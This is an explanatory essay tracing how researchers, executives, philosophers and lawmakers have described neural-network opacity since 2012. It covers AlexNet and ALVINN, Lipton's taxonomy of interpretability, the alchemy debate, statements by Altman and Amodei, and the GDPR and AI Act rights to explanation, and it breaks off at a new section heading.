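# How claims about neural network opacity have changed since 2012

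## What "black box" means and what was believed by 2012

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such networks pick out objects in photographs, diagnose diseases from scans and run chatbots such as ChatGPT. People have called them black boxes for decades, meaning roughly that data goes in, an answer comes out, and nobody can say what happened in between. Since 2012, when a neural network won a well-known image recognition contest by a wide margin, researchers, companies and governments have said at different times that these networks will never be understood, that they soon will be, and that they already are. To judge those claims, a reader needs to know roughly what a network contains, which is less mysterious than "black box" suggests, and which kind of ignorance each speaker means.

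### What a network contains

The basic part is the neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and puts the total through a simple function. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe the network that won the contest, and they write the total for a neuron with three inputs as

x = w₁f(z₁) + w₂f(z₂) + w₃f(z₃)

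where each w is a weight and each f(z) is the number that an earlier neuron passed on. Their function f leaves a positive total as it is and turns a negative one into zero. So if the incoming numbers are 0.5, 2 and 1, and the weights are 0.4, 0.3 and −1, the total comes to −0.2 and the neuron passes on zero. Change the last weight to −0.5 and the total becomes 0.3, which goes on to the next neurons. The number that a neuron passes on is its activation.

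Neurons are arranged in layers. Pixel values enter at the bottom, each layer computes its activations from those of the layer below, and the top layer gives a score for every possible label, such as "leopard", "cherry" or "grille". The layers in between are called hidden layers, although nothing in them is secret.

The weights start as random numbers, so the network's first answers are useless, and training adjusts them. For each batch of labelled examples, backpropagation calculates how a small change to each weight would change the error, and the training program then changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained their network on 1.2 million labelled photographs, going through the full set about 90 times, which took five to six days on two graphics processors. The network had 650,000 neurons and 60 million parameters, nearly all of them weights, and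 no person chose any of the values that training produced.

Anyone with a copy of a network can read every weight and, for any given photograph, every activation, and with enough patience could repeat the arithmetic by hand. So the claim that a network is opaque is a claim about understanding, and it means little unless the speaker specifies what is not understood and by whom.

### Five claims under one name

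At least five separate claims go by the name "black box".

The neuron claim is that a single neuron means nothing by itself. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (October 2016), which collects many of the standard statements, describes a network as storing what it has learned across a great many connections. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Irvine, compares looking for a piece of that knowledge to asking where in your brain you keep the first digit of your phone number.

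The decision claim is that nobody can give the reason for a particular output. The usual example is a refused loan, which banks in many countries must explain to the applicant. Zoubin Ghahramani of the University of Cambridge points out in the same article that a deep network might not be able to supply the reason.

The procedure claim, which goes further, is that nobody can recover the steps the network has learned for getting from the pixels of any picture to a label such as "leopard". Jeff Clune, then at the University of Wyoming, made a claim of this kind when he told the magazine that "we are no closer to understanding them than we are a human brain".

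Another claim, the theory claim, is that nobody can say why training, which adjusts millions of weights step by step, should produce a network that works on pictures it has never processed. Lipton (2016) makes a version of this claim in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, writing that the optimisation methods are demonstrably powerful, but researchers do not understand how they work and cannot guarantee in advance that they will work on a new problem.

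The access claim is that outsiders cannot inspect the system. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court heard the case of Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis could not examine how the program weighed its factors, which the company treated as a trade secret. His complaint did not depend on neural networks, since a secret one-page formula would have raised the same problem.

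In practice, one of these claims can be false while others are true. If a company publishes its weights, the access claim no longer holds, but the other four are unaffected. A bank might find out which entry on a form caused an application to be rejected and still not know the general procedure. A mathematician might one day prove why training works for networks that no one can interpret. Speakers have often confused the claims, however, and still do. For example, in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beisbart (2026) notes that many AI systems still count as black boxes and lists two questions as unsolved: why a system gives a certain output (the decision claim) and why some models do so well on new data (the theory claim).

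### Readable networks and unreadable ones before 2012

Bau (2024), in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, traces the worry about opaque learning machines to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1950 that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

Yet some early networks were readable. In the 1986 paper that made backpropagation popular, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams trained a tiny network to tell whether a row of six pixels was symmetric. They then found the whole learned procedure in its weights, where it can be checked by hand. For each hidden neuron, the weights on mirror-image pixels were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetric row cancelled out to zero. The weights on each side of the middle were in the ratio 1:2:4, so no asymmetric row could cancel by accident.

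Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN is a harder case because it did real work. Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, built the network, which steered a converted Chevrolet van, and later a more rugged successor, from camera images. The version first described in *ALVINN* had 1,217 input units feeding 29 hidden neurons, which fed 46 output units, most of which represented steering directions. It had about 37,000 weights. Pomerleau drew the weights of individual hidden neurons as pictures and interpreted them. One neuron responded to a light-coloured road in either of two positions and pushed the steering slightly left or slightly right to match. When he trained the network on roads of varying width, it developed different neurons, such as one that responded only to the road's left edge.

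By 1992 an ALVINN network had driven 21.2 miles on an open highway, and Pomerleau's doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), listed among its central claims that such networks "are not just black boxes". The thesis denied the neuron claim outright, twenty years before the modern argument began, but it also contains evidence of a problem with that denial. Pomerleau trained each network on less than two miles of road. The highway training images had a patch of grass from the median in the upper left corner, which a concrete barrier replaced on a bridge. According to Scientific American, the vehicle once swerved as it approached a bridge, and Pomerleau grabbed the wheel. He found the cause only after testing the network's responses to a long series of images. It had learned to steer by the grass along the verge, and the bridge had none. He could explain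 this one bad decision, but only after the event and through experiments on the network's behaviour, because being able to read individual neurons had not alerted him to the problem beforehand.

Other people at the time compared neural networks with expert systems, programs that reason from rules written by specialists. *Neural Nets Tell Why*, an April 1991 article in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, explained that users can ask an expert system which rules led to its conclusion, while a neural network holds only numerical weights. The article's remedy was sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each input affects the output.

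Through the 1990s, a small field of researchers tried a more ambitious remedy, which was to turn trained networks into rules. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik examined each neuron and wrote a rule for when it switches on, such as "if at least two of these three things hold". This method bears on the procedure claim, but the number of input combinations to search grows exponentially with the number of connections into a neuron, so it suited small networks. Mark Craven and Shavlik's program TREPAN instead queried a trained network and grew a decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no tests) that gave mostly the same answers. This method scales better but proves less, because a tree that agrees with a network most of the time need not work the way the network does.

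Meanwhile, statisticians had been arguing over whether any of this mattered. In 1984, Leo Breiman and his colleagues had published a standard method for growing decision trees, which are among the most readable models. In his 2001 essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, he described a split in his profession. Members of one culture assume a fairly simple form for the process that produced the data, estimate its parameters and draw conclusions from them. Members of the other treat the process as unknown, look for any function that predicts well, and judge it on new data. Breiman thought that nearly all statisticians belonged to the first culture and were wrong to stay there. He graded single decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction. He gave random forests, his own method of combining many trees, A+ for prediction and F for interpretability. He preferred the forests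 because he thought a model that predicts badly is a poor guide to nature, however easy it is to read.

### What the 2012 network showed of its own insides

Before 2012, most computer vision researchers disagreed with Breiman. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the field's leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and collaborators because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Krizhevsky and colleagues won this argument, so their account may be one-sided. The reviewers seem to have wanted a vision program to teach people something about vision, which a network that learned everything from examples did not do.

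The contest settled whether neural networks could perform well. Each entry had five guesses to place a photograph in one of 1,000 categories. The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection of millions of hand-labelled pictures. The winning entry, which averaged the predictions of seven networks, missed 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The network soon became known as AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky.

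The paper describes what the network had learned in about a page. Neurons in the first layer work directly on pixels, so their weights can be displayed as small colour pictures, and the paper shows all 96 of these filters. Most respond to edges or stripes at a particular angle and spacing, and others to blobs of colour, so the neuron claim was already false for at least this layer when the paper appeared. The network was split across two processors, and the filters on one were largely insensitive to colour while those on the other were largely colour-specific. This division appeared in every training run, regardless of the random starting weights.

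But the layer is very small. Its 96 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, have 34,848 weights in total, less than a tenth of one percent of the network. Pomerleau's entire first ALVINN was about that size. The part of a network that people could read by eye had hardly grown since the 1980s, although the whole network had become more than a thousand times larger.

"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" used a different method to examine the network's last hidden layer. That layer has 4,096 neurons, so each photograph produces a list of 4,096 activations, and two photographs count as similar if their lists are close together. For a picture of an elephant, the most similar training pictures were also of elephants, but in quite different poses and with pixels that did not match. This showed that the network had learned to group pictures by what they depict,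 but not how it did so. The paper's main finding about the middle layers was that they were needed, since removing any one of them lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. It offered no theory of why depth mattered. Researchers began trying to examine the neurons in those middle layers almost immediately.

### What would count as understanding

As neural networks spread after 2012, so did the complaint that they were black boxes, usually in contrast to simple statistical models, which were considered interpretable. Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, disputed this contrast in *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, a KDnuggets blog post that he expanded into the 2016 paper. He focused on the linear model, in effect a single neuron, which multiplies each input variable by one weight and adds up the results. Anyone can see what such a model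 does with five variables. But when there are a million, as in genetics, and the evidence is spread thinly over all of them, a summary of the few largest weights may badly misdescribe the model.

The weights can be misleading even in a small model. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. And linear models often perform as well as deep networks only after engineers have transformed the inputs so heavily that the variables no longer mean anything to a reader.

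More generally, he argued that "interpretable" had no agreed meaning. Some researchers wanted interpretability for trust, some to find causes, some for fairness, and some because a model can score well in testing and still be dangerous in use. One model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. That was true in the records because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have removed the care that kept them alive.

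Lipton then separated several things a person might mean by understanding a model. Simulatability means that someone can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning, and the neuron claim is roughly that networks lack this property. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method, as the theory claim does, and here he conceded that linear models have a clear advantage, since one can prove that their training arrives at a single solution. He treated explanations made after the fact separately, because they may be useful without revealing how the model works, and may also be plausible but wrong. He concluded that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say in which sense.

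This is an argument about words, without experimental evidence, and it proves a little less than people sometimes think. Lipton compares very large linear models with "comparatively compact neural networks", but the networks that worried people in 2016 were not compact. The blog post also acknowledges that deep networks may be harder to understand when there are few variables. The demand for a definition is still reasonable, and many claims from both optimists and pessimists do not meet it.

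*How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), by Jenna Burrell of the University of California, Berkeley, instead classifies opacity by its cause. Opacity may come from secrecy, when a company or state withholds its method; from illiteracy, when outsiders can see the code but cannot read it; or from a mismatch between the mathematics of learning over a huge number of variables and the way people reason. Publishing the code would address secrecy and teaching people to program would address illiteracy, but neither would remove the mismatch.

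Philosophers already had a term for something similar, "epistemic opacity". Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, and essentially opaque if the person's nature makes knowing them all impossible. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objected that Humphreys never makes clear which elements are relevant. If every addition in a computation counts, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition matters. If only the large steps count, a scientist may know them all. Humphreys's definition is still useful for tracking claims over time, because ordinary opacity is relative to a person and a time and so can end, whereas essential opacity cannot. Philosophers still dispute whether neural networks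 are essentially opaque.

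## What researchers and companies have said in talks, essays and interviews

Philosophers distinguish between opacity that can be overcome and opacity that is permanent. People who talk about neural networks in public seldom make this distinction, though many suggest in passing that the opacity is one kind or the other.

### The image-recognition years

In an October 2016 article for *Nature*, reprinted in *Scientific American*, the reporter Davide Castelvecchi quoted a range of opinions. The most pessimistic came from Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Columbia University, who said, "I think we are definitely losing ground to these algorithms." He compared a network to an alien whose eyes pick up a fourth primary colour and who would have great trouble describing to us what it sees. At some point, he said, an explanation is "like explaining Shakespeare to a dog". Lipson is making the procedure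 claim, that the steps exist but people can't follow them, and adding that people never will because they are the wrong sort of creature. He supports this only by comparison.

Stéphane Mallat, an applied mathematician at the École Polytechnique in Paris, made a similar point about medicine. He said that doctors can give reasons for a diagnosis, but that it takes twenty years to train a good one because the information is not in books. So there may be no short account of how to recognise a disease, whether a person or a machine does it. Pierre Baldi, who had made the comparison with a remembered phone number, thought scientists could trust neural networks as people trust their own brains, without knowing how they work.

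The experimental evidence in the article came mostly from Jeff Clune. In 2014 his group generated pictures that drew the strongest possible response from chosen neurons, and found that networks would label wiggly lines a starfish and black and yellow stripes a school bus. The same patterns fooled networks that had learned from different data. This is good evidence that people could not predict what a network would do with a strange input, but weaker evidence for Clune's broader claim that nobody was any closer to understanding networks than brains, because the experiment showed that stripes were enough to make a network answer "school bus", which is part of how it classifies images.

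An essay in Nautilus from the same period linked the complaint to safety, on the grounds that no one can predict when modern networks might fail because nobody knows quite how they work. This inference is too hasty, because people can estimate how often a system fails by testing it, even if they don't understand it. Understanding a system also doesn't guarantee that people will foresee its failures. Pomerleau could interpret his network's neurons but did not anticipate the trouble at the bridge.

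Will Knight's magazine article *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI* (April 2017) opened with an experimental car that researchers at the chip maker Nvidia had put on the roads of Monmouth County, New Jersey. Like ALVINN, it had learned to steer from a human driver's example. Knight wrote that if the car one day hit a tree or sat still at a green light, even its designers "may struggle to isolate the reason for any single action". He distinguished this decision claim from the access claim. He thought anyone who got hold of the mathematical models that already helped to decide parole and loans could work out how they reached their results.

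Knight's medical example, reproduced on the design blog Big Medium, was Deep Patient, a program that searched hundreds of thousands of medical records for patterns. It seemed to anticipate schizophrenia surprisingly well, which doctors find hard to do, and Joel Dudley, who led the project, could not say how. "We can build these models," he told Knight, "but we don't know how they work." His remark does not show how hard anyone had looked for an explanation. Clune, whom Knight also interviewed, now leaned towards thinking that the opacity was permanent. He said it might be in the nature of intelligence that only part of it is open to rational explanation.

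### Alchemy

In December 2017 the machine-learning conference NIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) gave its "test of time" award to Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, and Benjamin Recht for an older paper. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that the field had become "alchemy". Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) summarises his point as the field's growing reliance on tricks that work well in practice but that people understand very poorly.

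Rahimi was making the theory claim to fellow researchers: the people who trained networks could not say why their own methods worked. He was not complaining that the public could not follow a network's decisions. "If you're building photo-sharing services, alchemy is fine," he wrote in a blog post that Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes, but he thought AI had become too important to society for such slapdash development. At a later conference in Vancouver, he and several colleagues proposed remedies that do not require a theory. They suggested judging a new algorithm by its parts, deleting the parts one at a time to see whether the whole still works, and running basic sanity tests on the results. Krizhevsky and his colleagues had already done a little of this with AlexNet's middle layers.

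In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and, worse, wrong. He pointed out that the telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. This happens, he argued, because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has become useful. He likened criticising engineers for getting ahead of theory to criticising James Watt for not being Sadi Carnot, the physicist who later worked out the limits of heat engines.

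LeCun also resented having seen most of the field drop neural networks for more than ten years because they came with no proof that training would settle on a good answer. Researchers favoured methods that had such proofs, although networks often worked better. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

Rahimi and LeCun hardly differed on the facts. LeCun acknowledged that "we need better understanding of our methods", but he defended the field's ignorance as normal. They disagreed about whether such ignorance is a reason to hold back. LeCun's historical examples are a fair answer to anyone who thinks that engineering without theory is disreputable, but they also show that theory can take decades to arrive. Carnot published in 1824, more than half a century after Watt patented his improved engine. The telescope example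 also doesn't address Rahimi's point about health care or public life, because the harm from a bad telescope falls mostly on astronomers.

### The debate on whether interpretability is necessary

The same conference held a formal debate on whether machine learning needs interpretability, officially listed as NIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn [sic], Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017). The debate was part of a symposium. In the programme, NIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the symposium's organisers wrote that "straightforward black-box models will not suffice" for safe self-driving cars, because engineers need methods of understanding rare but costly mistakes.

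LeCun argued that interpretability is not necessary and that testing is what counts. He pointed out that doctors gave people aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that new drugs are accepted on the basis of trials, which start with animals and which doctors halt if too many patients die. He conceded only that the testing has to be careful.

Rich Caruana, who had worked on the pneumonia data described earlier, answered that people can find some faults only if they can read the model. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract of a talk he gave the same year, explains why the asthma pattern was so misleading. Besides receiving aggressive treatment, people with asthma probably pay closer attention to their breathing and go to a doctor sooner. The pattern was therefore real, and a researcher who tested the model on more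 records from the same hospitals would have repeatedly found its predictions correct, because those patients had also received early and aggressive care.

LeCun and Caruana were each right about a different kind of test. A test on old records would miss the fault. A trial in which the model decided whom to admit would catch it, but only by letting some asthma patients go without care. LeCun's comparison with drugs such as aspirin works only where developers run such trials, with the staging and stopping rules that protect patients. Caruana's case shows that reading a model can reveal a fault, but it leaves open whether anyone could read a large network well enough to find one.

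Caruana advised against using opaque neural networks where lives depend on them. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, a talk at the following year's conference, he accepted the trade-off between accuracy and readability in Breiman's grades. Breiman had chosen accuracy, but Caruana argued that doctors need to check and correct a model before they rely on it, so the trade-off limits how accurate a safely deployed model can be in hospitals.

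### Language models and the people who sell them

After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, chief executives began making the admissions that reporters had previously had to get from professors. On 16 April 2023, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made a mild form of the decision claim on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. He told the interviewer, Scott Pelley, that people in the field call one aspect of these systems a black box: "you can't quite tell why it said this, or why it got it wrong." Fortune (2023) reports that he was discussing chatbots' tendency to state falsehoods, and that he added that his engineers "have some ideas".

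The programme itself made much stronger claims. AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* (2023) quotes Pelley telling viewers of a machine that had "taught itself how to speak to humans like a peer". His main example was a Google language model that answered questions in Bengali, which he said nobody had trained it to know. BuzzFeed News reported that the model was PaLM, and that Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, had pointed out that Google's paper on PaLM lists Bengali as 0.026 percent of the training data. Google replied that it had never claimed otherwise, and said that nobody had trained PaLM to translate or answer questions and that the model had picked up those abilities from completing sentences.

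Google's narrower claim may be interesting, but it concerns how abilities arise in training, a theoretical question, and does not show that nobody can explain a particular answer. The broadcast version was false, and anyone with the paper could have corrected it without examining the network. The linguist Emily Bender also asked what a Google vice president meant by saying on the programme that the model could now translate "all of Bengali", and how anyone had tested it.

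Academics made a better-documented version of the theory claim a year later, in MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024). Statisticians had long taught that as a model grows, its errors on new data fall and then rise, because a model with many parameters can fit random quirks in its training examples. In 2018 Mikhail Belkin of the University of California, San Diego, and his colleagues found that in some models the errors then fell a second time as the model kept growing, an effect called double descent. Belkin thought he could roughly explain this, because a bigger model has more curves to choose from and is more likely to find a smooth one. "And then people made models that could speak 100 languages," he told the magazine, "and it was like, okay, we understand nothing at all."

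Researchers at OpenAI were training small models to add numbers, but the models memorised the examples and failed on new sums. The researchers accidentally left some runs going for days instead of hours, and were surprised to find that the models had learned to add. Belkin, using Rahimi's word, called the field's recipes more alchemy than chemistry.

Unlike most statements about opacity, these are experimental results, but they don't settle how much researchers fail to understand. Alicia Curth, a statistician at Cambridge, argued in the same article that double descent is an illusion. Belkin's group had measured a model's complexity by counting parameters, but Curth's group found that an extra parameter sometimes makes a model more complex and sometimes less. She said that with a better measure, the old statistics might hold, and that the mathematics to explain large models already exists.

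On 30 May 2024, Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, interviewed Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, by video link at a meeting in Geneva. Thompson recalled an earlier interview in which Altman had said he would worry less about AI if people could understand what happens inside it, down to a single neuron, and asked whether OpenAI had solved the problem. "We certainly have not solved interpretability," Altman replied, according to Digital Watch's machine-made transcript, *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024). Thompson then asked whether that was an argument against releasing more powerful models.

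Altman answered with Baldi's comparison but used it for a different purpose. He said that nobody understands Thompson's brain neuron by neuron either, but people know that Thompson can follow rules, and they can ask him to explain what he thinks. He added that the behaviour of OpenAI's systems was "extremely well characterized".

Both parts of this claim are open to doubt. Geoffrey Hinton said in an interview for WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* that when you are halfway through a sentence and find the next word, you have no idea why it came to mind, and the story you tell afterwards probably has some truth in it "but definitely not the whole story". If so, asking people to explain themselves is a weaker check than Altman supposed, and with people we at least have thousands of years of experience of how they behave. The behaviour may not be well characterised either. Less than three months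 earlier, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then on secondment to OpenAI, had told MIT Technology Review that "often when you do an experiment it surprises you".

Both optimists and pessimists have quoted Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. On 27 March 2025 its researchers announced work that Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI’s ‘black box’*, reported as a fundamental breakthrough in understanding how large language models work. The following month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on interpretability. He wrote that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and that they are right to be concerned.

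The two statements are compatible, because a new method can be a breakthrough even if most of what it could be used to study remains unexamined. But a reader who saw only one of them would be misled, and the breakthrough headline is easier to remember. Amodei's "we" also includes every developer, and his "how" covers at least the decision and procedure claims without separating them. The essay as a whole was hopeful. He thought recent advances had made it possible to succeed at interpretability before models reach an overwhelming level of power, and he set a target for 2027.

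By 2026 Anthropic was describing itself with more assurance. On *Interpretability*, the web page that introduces its research team, the company still presents explaining models' behaviour as a goal, but also says the team has developed techniques that "allow us to understand models' inner workings in plain language", and that these make unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning easier to detect. The claim does not specify how much of the inner workings can be understood, or how reliably. Anthropic also describes a shift from early work that mapped the mechanisms inside models to the growing use of such methods on real ones.

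Hardly any of these speakers addressed the neuron claim, which researchers can check more directly than the others. It was still disputed in 2026, when Nick Cammarata published an essay on it.

### Who gains from calling a network inexplicable

Campolo and Crawford (2020), in *Enchanted Determinism*, argued that talk of mystery shields the people who build deep learning systems. Developers and journalists present deep learning as so accurate, even "superhuman", that its judgment of a person seems to be a fact about that person (the determinism). They also present it as magic that nobody can explain (the enchantment). Together, these descriptions suggest a machine that is right and that no one can question, and when it does harm, no human seems to have made the decision. The argument borrows from the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that modern people had lost their sense of magic because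 they assume that calculation can master everything. Deep learning consists entirely of calculation, yet its own experts describe it in magical terms. One of the paper's cases is an attempt to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces.

Campolo and Crawford accept that theory cannot yet explain why deep learning works so well, but they object to the effect of this admission when it is combined with claims of superhuman insight. Thomasen and Kellen (2025) go further in *Smoke & Mirrors*, writing that people use claims to magic "strategically to avoid legal or moral responsibility". Supporting that claim requires evidence about motives, which is much harder to find than evidence about effects.

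The *60 Minutes* broadcast fits the theory well. It presented the software as both superhuman and a black box, which obscured the fact that someone at Google had chosen to put Bengali text into the training data. Mitchell said that belief in magic properties served the company's public relations. Bender told BuzzFeed News that such talk makes it harder to write appropriate regulation, and that companies should not be able to shift accountability onto "the so-called AI systems themselves". Fox News reported that she also objected to the remark that nobody understands the human mind either. She saw it as a way to evade accountability or to sell the software as human-like, and urged reporters to push back.

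Other statements fit this pattern poorly. Rahimi used the language of magic to criticise his own profession, which he wanted to be more rigorous. Knight concluded from the same opacity that deep learning should not spread into medicine and finance until researchers had made it easier to understand. Altman's admission that interpretability was unsolved did not protect him from criticism, because Thompson immediately cited it as a reason to stop releasing models.

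Whether opacity protects a company seems to depend on how the listener, or the law, treats it. If an injured person has to prove that the developer could have foreseen the harm, "nobody can explain it" is a useful defence. But the same claim shuts the developer out of the market if it has to give reasons before it may use the system, as a bank must when it refuses a loan. Companies also have older ways to avoid questions. The makers of COMPAS never needed to call their program mysterious, because they could withhold its workings as a trade secret.

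Firms can also profit from the opposite claim by selling transparency as a product, and buyers may find it hard to tell whether it works. In Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, Zachary Lipton complained that the discussion of interpretability had "gone completely off the rails." He said that models offered as interpretable often don't work well and that people are confused about what they deliver. Claims of transparency can also be used to head off regulation, as when investors told officials that the black box problem had been solved.

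Claims of opacity can raise research money. Two of the researchers who voiced concern in Castelvecchi's article had built more readable alternatives to deep learning. Lipson's program Eureqa finds short formulae with about a dozen parameters, and Zoubin Ghahramani's Automatic Statistician writes out an explanation of its analysis. The clearest case is *On Optimism for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Eric Ho, whose company, Goodfire, works on interpretability. Ho calls current training methods "fundamentally mysterious to us", but he also writes, "We reject the idea that AI needs to be a black box", and asks for "radically more investment". He presents the problem as both serious and solvable, and his business depends on it being both.

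He gives reasons that a reader can check. One is that researchers have complete access to a network's weights and activations and can repeat any experiment on it, which biologists cannot do with a living cell. He guesses that fewer than 150 people in the world work on interpretability full time, so progress may have been slow because so few have tried. He also concedes, against his company's interest, that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers will ever be able to explain.

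Such concessions deserve more weight than the statements around them. Amodei's admission is awkward for a company that sells Claude, but it also helps that company seek support for interpretability research, so it is hard to know how far it went against his interests. Altman's is easier to judge, because he said that OpenAI did not understand its models when he had good reason to say that it did. Two of the company's best-known safety researchers had just left, one of them with a public complaint about its priorities, and Thompson was asking him to reassure the audience.

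## What laws, official reports and lobbyists have said

People who draft laws about AI opacity have to specify who owes an explanation, to whom, and of what. In the years after 2016, most of them focused on individual decisions, such as a refused loan or a denied benefit. After language models spread, officials began writing about frontier models, the most capable general AI models of the day, and asked for different things.

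### Europe's right to an explanation

The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016 and has applied it since May 2018. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. A 1995 directive, written before the deep learning boom, already gave people a right to know the logic involved in automatic processing, which then usually meant a scorecard or a set of rules. Legislators assumed that a logic existed and that the company knew it. The customer's difficulty was getting the company to disclose it, which is the access claim.

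In a 2016 paper, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman of the University of Oxford argued that the GDPR would in effect create a "right to explanation" for anyone subject to an algorithm's decision. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how the inputs relate to the prediction, such as which inputs matter most or whether the model is less likely to recommend loans for minority applicants. They knew this would be hard for neural networks, but they treated it as a problem for computer scientists to solve.

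Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, also at Oxford, replied that no such right existed. The words "an explanation of the decision reached" appear only in recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but is not binding. The European Parliament had wanted the right in the binding text, but the negotiators left it out. Wachter and her colleagues also distinguished explaining how a system works in general, which a company can do before making any decisions, from explaining why the system reached a particular decision. They read the binding articles as requiring only the general kind of explanation. On that reading, a lender must tell you that it looks at income and payment history, but need not tell you why it turned you down. Their argument was about what the legislators had enacted and had little to do with what engineers could explain.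 They supported a right to explanation and suggested how to add one.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the right to an explanation of automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) on 27 February 2025, nearly nine years after the General Data Protection Regulation was adopted. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's finances too weak. The court held that the customer had a "genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism worked and its result. The agency had to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data in a form the customer could follow, and a complicated formula was not enough. If the agency thought the details were a trade secret, it had to show them to the regulator or a court,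 which would decide how much the customer could see.

Goodman and Flaxman were roughly right about the law, but whether they were right about the technology depends on how much the judges meant to require. One way to comply, according to the judgment, is to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. An agency might say, for example, that it would have approved the customer with one missed payment instead of three. It can find this out by changing the input and running the model again, without understanding how the model works inside. (Wachter and Mittelstadt, with Chris Russell, had themselves proposed explanations of this kind soon after denying that the GDPR required any.) But the judgment also refers to "the procedure and principles actually applied", which seems to require more. A company that uses a scorecard can supply these, but one that uses a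 large neural network may only be able to say what would have changed the result, and the judgment leaves open whether that would be enough.

Some philosophers think the law requires something impossible. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, argues that nobody will ever explain a deep network completely. Part of the argument draws on a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which cartographers draw a map as large as the empire it represents, and later generations find it useless. Likewise, an explanation of a model has to leave something out to be useful. That seems right, but it is no objection to the court, which also rejected a complete but useless description when it refused to accept the bare formula. Demichelis goes further and says that if neuron 456 passes on the number 0.42, the number means nothing. This is the strongest form of the claim that individual neurons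 have no meaning, and the edge and colour detectors in AlexNet's first layer show that it doesn't hold everywhere.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains more duties of this sort, though most are less demanding than they first appear. Article 13 covers high-risk systems, such as those employers use in hiring and banks use in lending. Developers must make these systems "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Their instructions must also describe the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so the legislators evidently expected some systems to have no such capacity.

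Article 86 is the AI Act's own right to explanation. Someone seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision. A bank might reply that it refuses everyone who scores below 600 and that this applicant scored 540. That would describe the system's role quite accurately without explaining how the system produced the score. Courts may ask for more, but the wording does not clearly oblige a bank to explain the network itself.

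Developers can meet Article 10 without any interpretability research, because it requires them to examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Demichelis mentions image software that added a human arm when asked for a dumbbell. It did this because every training photograph of a dumbbell showed somebody holding it, which anyone could have noticed by looking at the photographs.

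Under the AI Act as adopted, Articles 13 and 86 were both to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending. It did not propose changing the date for Article 86. Under this proposal, a rejected loan applicant could demand an explanation from a bank more than a year before the bank's supplier had to build a system that helps to provide one.

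### Keeping black boxes out

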